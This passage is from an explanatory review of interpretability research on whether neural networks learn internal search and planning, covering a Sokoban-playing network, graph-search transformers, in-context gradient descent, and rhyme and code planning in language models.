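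Four ticks later, the network settles on a direction for the box. The short-term channels inhibit one another at every square, so a small advantage for one grows until the others shut down, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Here the down channel wins because it reinforces itself slightly more than the right channel does. The extension kernels then spread the result along the routes and stabilize the plan to go down first.

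Other channels turn the box's route into actions. The agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so an agent-down channel copies the box-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels also extend a path from the agent to the box. Another group of channels picks out the next move at the agent's position and spreads it across the board, where the output stage reads it. After the agent moves, the new picture of the board erases the completed step from the plan.

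To test the selection mechanism, the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes then stayed active, which shows that the network had represented both at once and that these connections normally eliminate one.

### Dead ends

A search also needs a way to abandon a route that fails. In a larger level, the network works backward from the target to a junction. It extends the route straight ahead, because the straight kernels are stronger than the turning ones, and the route runs into a wall. The wall produces a negative value in the path channel. The same kernels that extended the route carry this value back to the junction, where the first direction weakens and the other takes over. The new branch meets the route coming from the box, which completes the solution.

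When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall instead of backtracking. They repeated the intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had collapsed next to a negative value. It prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as the winner-takes-all mechanism. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by filtering out those cases.

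The account also explained an earlier failure. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had replaced the network's output stage, which only accepts boards of the original size, to test the network on larger ones. It solved long zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on anything bigger, however much time it had, because the signal in the path channels fades as a route gets longer. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. At 1.4, the plan for one very large level got stuck in a loop and the network could not backtrack. The successful fix is good evidence for the account, because the account predicted it and the researchers had not built the account around these levels.

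### How much of the network the account covers

If the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, erasing their memory should greatly reduce the share of levels the network solves. The researchers replaced the values in a group of channels with those the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty memory. This removes what the channels had accumulated but leaves their immediate calculations intact. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also tested random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

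Editing the channels also steered the agent better than editing through the probes had, although how much better depends on which movements are compared.

| Intervention | Box movement | Agent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, each alternative direction counted separately | 49.3% | 7.1% |
| Probe, success if any alternative works | 82.5% | 20.7% |
| Path channels, success if any alternative works | 86.3% | 53.2% |

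For box movements, the fair comparison is between the last two rows, and their gap of about four points is within the margin of error. For agent movements, the channels do much better. They score 53.2%, partly because the agent channels have no effect while the agent is pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude those moments. Editing the channels that pick out the next move changed that move in about 99% of cases.

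Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting points, and most of these networks also had the winner-takes-all pattern. So the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run, though all five networks share the same design. In the main network, the winner-takes-all pattern appeared after 19 million of the two billion training steps.

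The account is incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no label, and the labels for the 29 combined channels are loose. When the researchers used a linear formula to predict each channel from object positions and the network's future moves, the average correlation was 48% for the combined channels and 40% for the unlabeled ones. They describe such figures as lower bounds because a linear formula misses much of the channels' behavior. They also cannot explain why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, or what determines when it switches from one box to another.

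### Does the network search?

The three papers differ on this question. Bush and colleagues describe a bidirectional search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that the network does not search. The 2025 paper describes counterparts to most parts of a search algorithm. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three, so they don't come from rival groups.

The disagreement was partly about evidence. One of the 2024 paper's three reasons for doubting that the network searches was that it had found no sign of the network holding several plans at once. Instead, one plan seemed to replace another. The level with two routes now provides evidence of plans held at the same time, along with a mechanism that chooses between the routes.

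The researchers had also looked for a value attached to each plan. The network is trained to estimate its future reward, and they trained probes to predict this estimate from its memory. Probes covering the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation, but probes covering one square at a time did much worse, and nothing in their outputs looked like separate values for separate plans. If the later account is right, these probes were trained on the wrong quantity, because the network chooses between routes by the strength of its path channels, and there is no reason for that strength to match its estimate of future reward.

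The remaining reason was a comparison with A\*, a standard search algorithm that examines positions one by one, starting with the most promising. The number of positions A\* examined was only weakly related to how long the network needed to wait. This is evidence against a search like A\*, but not against search in general. For example, a network that extends many routes at once needs more time for a longer route, not for more positions. The 2024 paper acknowledged that the network might be searching with a different heuristic.

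The rest of the disagreement is about definitions. A network that backs out of dead ends meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning even if it never compares two complete plans. The 2024 definition of search is stricter because it requires the network to choose the plan whose predicted outcome has the highest value. The Sokoban network clearly generates more than one partial plan and selects between them, but whether it selects by value depends on what the strength of a path channel measures.

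### Path strength as value

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the future reward from a situation or action. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that path strength plays a similar role. Targets raise it and walls lower it, and these effects spread along a route in both directions. The network then chooses the stronger route.

The researchers tested the comparison on a level with a 13-step route and a 7-step route to the same target. Before the first move, they wrote both routes into the network's memory, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, because its last squares lay in a straight line and so filled in more strongly. When they left three squares out of the long route and two out of the short one, the network chose the short one.

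An accurate estimate of reward would have been higher for the short route both times. The long route takes six more steps, which add 0.6 in penalties, and training also discounts later rewards. The network seems to select whichever route connects first, with some advantage for straight lines. In normal play, this usually produces the same choice as an estimate of reward would, because routes grow one square at a time, so short ones connect sooner.

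Path strength determines which route survives, as the interventions on walls and on the winner-takes-all kernels show. It reflects whether the box can get through but doesn't measure how good the outcome is, so it is not a value function in the usual sense. The test used a single level with an artificial starting memory, so it can't show how often path strength and outcome quality would diverge in practice. Path strength also differed from a value function in the tie between down and right, where the two routes were equally good and a fixed bias in the weights decided between them.

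The network grows several routes, discards the blocked ones and keeps the one that connects first. This counts as search under the 2024 definition if feasibility and signal strength count as an evaluation, but not if the network must predict how well each plan turns out.

### The claim of a mesa-optimizer

The 2026 revision of *Interpreting learned search* goes further and uses the network to answer "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The Sokoban network counts as agentic because it chooses actions in an environment. The term excludes systems that optimize only their predictions, such as networks that fit a regression line to the examples in their input.

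The evidence for internal optimization is strong. The network improves its plan over successive ticks, abandons failed routes and chooses between alternatives, and researchers have traced each of these behaviors to particular weights. There is little doubt that the network meets Taufeeque and colleagues' earlier standard of a causally represented plan.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer also requires the system to explicitly represent the objective function it searches with. The Sokoban network has channels that mark the targets, and its kernels favor routes that reach them. One could call this an explicit representation of the goal "boxes on targets". But researchers have not identified any part of the network that scores a finished plan against that goal. The score emerges from how the signals spread, and it also depends on the shape of the route and the order in which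 its pieces join.

Taufeeque and colleagues add that the learned value differs from the training reward because path strength ignores the cost of each step, though they consider the difference harmless. Whether this is right depends on what counts as the objective. The strength of a finished route does not depend on its length, but the process that builds routes favors short ones. If the objective includes everything that determines which plan the network chooses, the network prefers short routes, though imperfectly. If it includes only path strength, the objective differs from the one the network was trained on, but the network behaves almost as if the two were the same.

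The claim is most secure for how the network chooses a route for a single box. The network plans for each box separately, and this sometimes goes wrong. In one level, it kept putting two boxes on the same target in turn, removing each to make room for the other. Solving a level also requires moving the boxes in the right order, as in the case where waiting led the network to move box A before box C. Nobody has yet found the mechanism that decides the order, so we don't know whether the network chooses it by comparing complete solutions or by using heuristics.

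## Graph search and gradient descent in small transformers

Researchers didn't know in advance which algorithm the Sokoban network would use, so they had to work it out channel by channel. A claimed detection is easier to check on tasks with well-understood solution methods, because researchers can predict what each layer should compute if the network uses one of them. Two such tasks are finding a route through a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) and fitting a rule to a few data points.

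### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, studied a transformer trained to find paths in trees, which are graphs that branch out from a single root and never rejoin. Each tree had 16 nodes. The model received the edges in random order, the root, and a goal at the end of a branch, and had to write out the path from root to goal. It had six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million weights, about as many as the Sokoban network. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

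Brinkmann and colleagues found that their model starts at the goal and works up to the root, a method they call backward chaining. This is easier than starting at the root, which requires choosing the branch that contains the goal. Every node except the root has exactly one parent, so the route up involves no choices.

Suppose the edges A→B, B→C and C→G lead to the goal G. In the first layer, the model attaches each parent to its child, so the position for G also holds C. It also copies G to the position where it will write its next answer. Layer 2 then adds G's parent C at that position, layer 3 adds B, and layer 4 adds A. With six layers, the model can climb five edges this way.

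A linear probe confirmed the first step. At the child's position, its F1 score for recovering the whole edge was 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. To test the climbing step, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one taken from a different input. The inputs are chosen so that the two activations should represent the same thing if the hypothesis is right. If the head in layer 3 writes only the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that place. After such swaps, the model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. This test is stricter than ordinary patching because it also checks what the activation represents. The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the model was trained on shuffled lists.

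On longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions that hold no other useful information, such as commas, and then joins them to the path from the goal where they overlap. When the researchers replaced the activations at these positions with ones from another tree, performance was unchanged on paths of up to four edges, hardly changed on paths of five, and fell on longer ones.

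The model also has a fallback for long paths. Its last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. This is often a good guess when the goal is far away, but it ignores where the goal is. So the model runs a multi-step algorithm on some inputs and relies partly on a heuristic for others, and we could not tell the difference from its accuracy alone.

Writing out intermediate steps can substitute for depth. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the tree task in single-layer transformers, which can write the path from the goal to the root one edge at a time and then reverse it.

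### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Backward chaining from a single node adds only one edge per layer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) describes a much faster method in transformers trained on directed graphs without loops, where branches can rejoin. The model receives the edges, a start node and a goal node, and outputs only the next node on a route from the start to the goal.

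The training data was critical. Randomly generated graphs rarely require a model to look more than one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look further. The researchers therefore built a training set in which all search distances were equally common and simple heuristics did not work. A six-layer model trained on this set was almost perfect on every type of test graph, with up to 41 nodes.

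Saparov and colleagues propose that the model stores, for each node, a set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. Suppose the start has edges to A and P. From A, a chain runs through B, C, D, E, F, G and H to the goal, I, while the chain from P leads elsewhere. To choose between A and P, the model has to compute that the goal is reachable from A, eight edges away. At first, each node's set contains only the next node. In each later layer, the model finds the farthest node in each node's set and adds that farthest node's set to it.

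| Stage | Set stored for A | Set stored for C | Set stored for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges read | B | D | F |
| First merge | B, C | D, E | F, G |
| Second merge | B, C, D, E | D, E, F, G | F, G, H, I |
| Third merge | B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I | D, E, F, G, H, I | F, G, H, I |

A's reach doubles with each merge, from one edge to two, four and eight, because the sets that A copies have been growing too. For the third merge, A copies from E, which has already collected F, G, H and I. Adding one edge per layer would take seven layers to get from one edge to eight, instead of three. After k merges, the reach is 2^k edges, so ten merges could cover 1,024. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same relation in a proof, where J layers that pass information along extend each edge's memory to a radius of 2^J.

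To check whether trained models work this way, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation for one input at a time:

1. They set each attention weight (how much one position takes from another) to zero or to a large value. They marked the connection as important if this lowered the score of the model's answer or disturbed an important connection in the last layer.
2. For each important connection, they changed the name of one node or erased one position in the input, to find out which facts about the input the connection depended on.
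3. Working forward from the first layer, they kept only connections that earlier ones could account for and that led to the answer.

These steps don't require a guess about the algorithm. The researchers introduce their hypothesis afterwards, when they check whether the remaining connections merge reachable sets. They tested 2,000 inputs, and the hypothesis fit almost all of them in the trained models but not in an untrained one.

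The trained models often merge smaller sets than they could. They had more layers than their training graphs required, so training did not reward efficiency. Saparov and colleagues use this to explain why a model trained on search distances of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

### Larger graphs

Training became unreliable as the graphs grew. An eight-layer model trained on 236 million examples had almost no chance of learning the task for the largest graphs. In a separate experiment on graphs of up to 31 nodes, a model's size had no clear relation to the amount of training it needed.

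They also let models work step by step. In one version, the model received the nodes a depth-first search had visited so far and had to give the next one. Depth-first search follows one route until it gets stuck, then backs up. Three layers were enough to learn this, but the task still got harder as the graphs grew. Bigger models needed fewer examples but more total computation.

Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, though they say much larger models or different training methods might succeed. Eight layers are more than enough in principle for graphs with a few dozen nodes, so the difficulty seems to be finding the right weights. Because the models were tiny and trained only on graph problems, the result is weak evidence about what a large language model can do.

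### Reachability and search

A tree has only one route up from the goal, so backward chaining from the goal does not count as search. On short paths, Brinkmann's model assembles the rest of its path before it outputs the next node, so it has a plan and uses look-ahead, but it has no alternative paths to compare. Its method for longer paths is closer to search, because it builds several partial paths and uses those that connect.

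Merging reachable sets is a borderline case of search. A and P can count as candidate answers, which the model evaluates by checking whether each one's set contains the goal. On that reading the model searches, and most computer scientists would probably agree. But the model would compute A's set the same way whatever the goal was, and the set doesn't record the order of the nodes, so it isn't a plan. The process is similar to compiling a table of which stations are connected by rail and then looking up two of them.

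The evidence that the model compares branches is also weaker than the description of the algorithm suggests. Saparov and colleagues counted an input as explained if a chain of merges linked the output to every node on the correct route, whether or not the model had explored the wrong branches. A model that only traced routes back from the goal could meet this criterion, and they acknowledge that the algorithm might run in that direction. A more direct test would be to edit P's set so that it appeared to contain the goal, and check whether the model became more likely to choose P.

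### A step of gradient descent by hand

Gradient descent is the usual method for training neural networks. It measures the error of the current weights, changes them slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and repeats. In in-context learning, a language model's weights do not change, but it can often solve a new problem after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. Some researchers argue that transformers learn to run a version of gradient descent internally on these examples.

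Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, showed how one attention layer can carry out one step. Suppose the prompt gives two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for y when x is 3. The rule is y = 2x. Gradient descent can find it by starting with a slope W of 0 and reducing the error

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (W·x_i − y_i)²

where N is the number of examples. Each step changes the slope by

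ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W·x_i − y_i)·x_i

where η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.2, the first change is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The slope is now 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3.

An attention layer can produce the same prediction without storing a slope. Each example token holds x and y, and the question token holds 3 and 0. The layer multiplies the question's x by each example's x, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies each product by −y from the same example, which gives −6 and −24, and sums the results to get −30. Multiplying by η/N = 0.1 gives −3, which the layer adds to the 0 in the question token. The output stage reverses the sign to give a prediction of 3.

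The layer also reduces the examples' y-values from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, the amounts that a slope of 1 leaves unexplained. An identical second layer can therefore continue from these values.

| Stage | y in first example | y in second example | Prediction for x = 3 | Equivalent slope | Error L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.25 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.31 |

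An observer can calculate the slope and the error from the tokens, but neither appears anywhere in the network. The construction uses linear attention, which omits softmax, the step most transformers use to turn the comparisons into positive shares that add up to 1.

### What training finds

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on thousands of new regression problems, each with its own rule and ten examples. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets gave a layer that worked equally well. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. This is good evidence of a match, because two different methods can solve the same task and still fail in different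 ways. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) helps explain the match by proving that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent.

The match is looser for deeper networks, which outperform plain gradient descent. Their behavior fits a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. But for a five-layer network, the researchers had to tune ten extra numbers to get this fit, and averaging the weights no longer worked reliably.

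These networks had been trained only on regression problems, so it is not surprising that they learned a regression method. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Each item was a list of numbers, and each sequence had its own hidden rule for turning one item into the next. To predict well, a network had to infer the rule from the sequence so far, with each pair of neighboring items serving as an example.

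If such a network fits a rule internally, it first has to combine the two items of each pair. After the first layer, probes could recover the previous item from the current item's position almost perfectly. Probes for the next item became more accurate from layer to layer, which is consistent with a gradually improving estimate.

The researchers also compared ordinary transformers with an algorithm they had designed, which rescales the inputs over several steps so that a final gradient step lands close to the best-fitting rule. As sequences got longer, the errors of three- and seven-layer networks fell almost exactly as the algorithm's errors did with three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks. In the long run, any good method would approach the best-fitting rule, so the match at three layers, where the predictions are still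 some way off, is more informative than the match at seven.

A rival explanation is that the network finds the most similar earlier item and copies whatever followed it. This method needs softmax and gets worse as the items contain more numbers. But when the items contained enough numbers, replacing a softmax layer after the first with a linear one had little effect on performance, which counts against the copying explanation for these networks. Still, much of the evidence for the deeper networks consists of probes and matching error curves. A stronger test would be to edit the estimate in a middle layer and check whether later layers continue from the edited value.

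### The dispute over language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that such results don't carry over to language models trained on ordinary text. In their view, evidence that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task offers little support for the claim that in-context learning is gradient descent in any pretrained model, on any well-defined task.

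One of their objections is that earlier studies trained networks directly on the kind of problem later used to test them. The 2023 experiments partly address this, because those networks were trained only to predict the next item. But each training sequence was still implicitly a rule-fitting problem, and ordinary text is much less uniform.

Another objection is that the weights of real models don't resemble those in the 2022 construction. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the construction's weight matrices would be zero, while the real model's matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weaker than it looks because, as Von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out, only certain products of the matrices need to match, and two matrices full of nonzero numbers can have a product that is mostly zeros. The same reply applies to the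 observation that GPT-J, another language model, kept its in-context ability while its weights kept changing during a stretch of training, since many different weights can implement the same step.

The order of the examples is a more serious problem. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied. This rules out an exact equivalence with ordinary batch gradient descent, but the model could still be doing something similar. Each position in a language model can use only what came before it, and stacking gradient-like steps under that restriction can also make the result depend on order. However, the hypothesis becomes harder to refute as it allows more variants.

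Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with training all or part of the model on the same examples, and found that the two changed the model's output in different ways. This is evidence against the idea that a prompt works like a short round of extra training. It is less relevant to von Oswald's hypothesis, in which gradient descent adjusts a small implicit model that exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

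Later work has extended the gradient-descent account and offered alternatives. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax may learn to classify examples in context by a form of gradient descent based on similarity measures. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) questions whether unmodified attention is suitable for in-context learning on general tasks. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that any model trained to predict the next item necessarily learns to adapt to its context, whatever its architecture. If they are right, in-context learning by itself is not evidence that a model contains an optimizer.

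*Context Collapse* (2026) presents the gradient-descent account alongside another, in which the model infers which task the examples come from. The two are compatible in some cases. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the algorithm they found in 2023 also infers the most probable hidden rule, given the right assumptions about how the sequences are generated. For those networks, inference describes what the network computes, and gradient descent describes how. Whether the same is true of a language model depends on what its layers do, which cannot be established from the model's success with new examples.

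### Fitting a rule without acting

The regression networks perform internal optimization, because each layer improves a candidate answer by a measure that an observer can write down. They don't search, since they hold only one candidate at a time. It is less clear whether they are mesa-optimizers in Hubinger's sense, because the error measure is implicit in the update and the network never computes it. Von Oswald and colleagues use the term mainly to emphasize that the optimizer comes from training rather than being built in.

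The internal objective can still fail to match the task. After training on sequences, the 2023 networks received ordinary regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. A network that treats every pair of neighbors as an example will fit a rule from x₁ to y₁, as it should, but also from y₁ to x₂, which are unrelated. The networks' predictions improved as they saw more examples but remained worse than those of regression on the correct pairs. A standard fitting method that used the same overlapping pairs had a similar error curve.

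This mismatch lacks the features that make a misaligned mesa-optimizer worrying. The network does not plan or take actions, which is why Taufeeque and colleagues exclude such systems from their claim about agentic mesa-optimizers. Its objective is to reduce the error on the numbers in the current prompt, so the objective changes with each prompt. A detector that looked only for layers that repeatedly improve an answer would flag this network as readily as the one that plays Sokoban.

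## Planning ahead in language models

A chess puzzle has a best line and a tree has a route to its goal, so researchers know which future steps to look for inside the network. In ordinary text they don't, because most sentences could continue in many ways. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running through its layers once for each. It may improvise, choosing each word only when it gets there, or it may plan, choosing a later word first and writing toward it. Rhyming verse is a convenient test because the rhyme restricts the last word of a line before the line begins but leaves the earlier words fairly free.

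### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out when it had chosen "rabbit", they used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as a set of features. Theirs had 30 million features. Only a small fraction are active at once, and each tends to respond to one concept. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

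Working backward from "rabbit", the researchers found features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", already active on the newline, the token that separates the two lines. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended its line with "a powerful habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit. In another test, they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from a different poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it affected the last word only at the newline. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, considers this result the sharpest evidence for planning. If the model had improvised, the intervention should have worked next to the rhyme, several words later.

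The researchers also injected a planned word into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. After the line "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", for example, injecting the "green" feature led it to write "And all the world is wet and green". The new line no longer rhymes, but it leads naturally to its last word.

The 70% figure shows that the model can write toward a word that researchers inserted, but not how often it plans a word itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the transcoder missed some features or because the model doesn't always plan.

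In the carrot poem, at least, the model planned the end of the line and used that plan to write the words before it. It also held two candidates at once, which is part of what search requires. But nobody identified a step that compares "rabbit" with "habit". If the sound of "grab it" simply triggered both words, "rabbit" more strongly, suppressing "rabbit" would still leave "habit" as the next choice.

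The method depends heavily on content. The researchers could recognize the plan because it consisted of ordinary English words and they knew which sounds rhyme.

### Trying it on other models

Jacopin repeated the intervention on four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. At first, his prompts stopped just before the rhyme. As with Claude, the intervention worked at only one position, but in all 247 cases with a clearly detectable effect, that position was the last token of the prompt. Randomly chosen features also tended to have their largest effect there, though it was much smaller. The position therefore mostly reflects where an intervention most directly influences the next word, and is only weak evidence of when the model chose the rhyme.

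Jacopin then let the models compose a whole line and intervened at the newline before it. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change. When he injected "around", a typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends with the poem's original rhyme.

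He may have chosen the wrong features. The Anthropic researchers found theirs by tracing back from a finished rhyme. He selected his by the words they promote in the output, so he may have found features that make the model write a word immediately and missed those that represent a plan to write it later. His last experiment avoids this problem by using activation patching, which doesn't rely on features. He took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth, and copied all of the newline's activations from one poem to the other at every layer. The fourth line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without patching. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

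This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't store its rhyme at the newline, but it doesn't rule out planning elsewhere. The model could still use information from the last word of the third line, which Jacopin left unchanged. *What's the Plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models, and in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters, steering seems to work at that last word.

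*Where's the Plan?* covers three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line boundary in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information.

### One word ahead

A small model may be able to plan a word or two ahead but not a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen tested this in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to anticipate "accountant" to predict "an" as the next word.

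The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the middle two sometimes got "an" right. Only the largest got it right more than 80% of the time. The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could find the later word. In a similar task about how many dogs were left, they could work out that the answer was one and still write "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that represent the later word, such as "accountant", before the model has written the article. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". In examples where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five greatly improved its performance. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which the models write by default. Multiplying by five also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

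The "accountant" feature influences the output mostly through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an". When the researchers froze all other features, so that a change to "accountant" could affect the output only directly, the effects became much weaker. The simpler explanation, that the feature promotes "an" directly because the two words often occur together, therefore can't account for most of the influence.

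The same models planned much less when writing couplets. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines, and the largest model completed about 60% of them with a rhyme. When they replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with features for a different sound, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. So a representation formed before the second line affects the word that ends it.

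One experiment tested whether the rest of the line also prepared for the new rhyme. The last word was removed from both the original line and the line written under steering, and the steered model then finished each one. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases, which suggests that the earlier words in the steered line had not been chosen to fit that rhyme.

The features show a process close to improvisation. The rhyme has little effect on how the model writes most of the second line. Features that detect the approaching end of a line then cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

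Only a small minority of couplets involved a more specific plan, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen injected features of this kind into unrelated children's stories, the models often wrote the word but rarely wrote a coherent passage leading up to it. Larger models did so more often than smaller ones, which matches the trend with size in the results for "an".

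Size may not be the only cause, because the models in these comparisons also differ in training and in the quality of the transcoders available for them. Jacopin found larger effects in Qwen3-0.6B than in Qwen3-1.7B, though both were too weak to change what the models wrote. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because the model always receives the correct previous word. If it wrongly predicts "a" during training, it still receives "an" as input for the next prediction, so the mistake doesn't affect the text it has to continue. Training a model by reward on text it has written itself might therefore encourage more planning.

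### Planning or improvising in code

Programming gives a model more reason to plan, because an early choice can make the rest of a program impossible to complete correctly. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set two conditions for saying that a feature plans for a future token:

- *Future-token encoding.* The future token is among those the feature most strongly promotes.
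- *Precursor influence.* Suppressing the feature early changes the next token and at least one token after it, and the future token no longer appears.

They applied these criteria to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. Given the line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria, and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model had found a good rhyme by improvising.

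They also examined 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, while the other 36 gave no clear result. In one of the planning cases, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires the index 1 near the end of the instruction. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this part. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

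However, precursor influence only requires the words in between to change, not that they were helping the model reach the future token. Suppressing any feature needed for the comma would also remove the "1", because there is no place left for it once the bracket is closed. The other condition narrows the candidates, but a general feature for sorting by a key might pass both. Hanna and Ameisen's test with the unfinished lines is stricter because it measures whether the earlier words make the later one more likely.

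Nainani and colleagues also tested the base model, the version before instruction training. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. One failure was a program for tetrahedral numbers, the numbers of balls in triangular pyramids. The correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, contains a "2". The base model had features for this "2" and for a minus sign, which belongs to a wrong formula. It wrote the wrong formula, but when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one.

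In this experiment, a language model represented parts of two rival solutions and produced the worse one. This resembles the stage of search that generates candidates, followed by a poor choice. But the experiment doesn't show that the model predicted how either solution would turn out. Removing the stronger of two competing tendencies would have had the same result even without such a prediction.

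### Preparing for later tokens without naming them

All of these studies had to specify the future word before they could look for it. An earlier paper, *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024), tested without specifying a word whether a model computes things at one token that are useful only at later ones.

Training can encourage planning ahead because each token's computation reads activations from earlier tokens. Training on an error at token 20 therefore adjusts how the model processes token 10 as well as token 20. The model may learn to prepare information at token 10 that doesn't help predict the next token but is useful later, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Alternatively, the information that helps predict the next token may also be useful later, which they call the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

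To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which an error at a later token could not adjust the computation at earlier ones. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training does not push it to make them useful for later tokens. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, the ordinary model probably depends on pre-caching.

They first checked the method on a task designed to require preparation. At each step n, a two-layer transformer received a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which was either 0 or 1. It had to output

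y_n = z_n × [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) × x_n

The network had to output the current number when the switch was off, and the sum of the sines of ten earlier numbers when it was on. It could compute each sine when the number arrived and add them up later, or compute all ten at once in its second layer, which is much harder.

The ordinary network prepared the sines in advance, and probes found each one in the network's first layer. When the switch was on 10% of the time, the ordinary network's error was 0.016, compared with 0.97 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary network prepared the sines even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which gave each sine about a 90% chance of never being needed.

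The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on web text.

| Version of GPT-2 | Prediction error (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Reads a frozen ordinary model's past activations | 3.26 |
| Cannot read past activations | 5.33 |

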